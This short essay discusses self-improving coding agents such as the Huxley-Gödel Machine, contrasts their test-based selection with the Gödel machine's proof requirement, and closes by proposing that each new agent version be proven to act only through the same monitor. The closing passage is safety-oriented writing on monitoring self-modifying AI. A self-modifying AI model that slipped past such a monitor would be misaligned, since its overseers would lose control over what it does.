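The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, describes coding agents that edit their own code and grow a tree of modified versions. Earlier systems of this type mainly extended the versions that scored best on programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found that a version's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. They present their method as an approximation of the Gödel machine,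 but it uses estimates where the original required a proof.

The Gödel machine needs axioms that describe its environment, and nobody has axioms for what programmers will ask of a coding agent. Such an agent also gets most of its ability from a large language model, which network verifiers are far from being able to verify.

Lean's developers came closer to Schmidhuber's rule when they proved that the Rust translation of their checker con-leche matches the original. But people chose to make the translation, and a proof checker's job is defined far more exactly than a coding agent's.

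A self-improving agent could use tests to measure whether a new version is better at its work, and a proof to show that the new version can still act only through the same monitor. Engineers could write that proof today for a small enough monitor.
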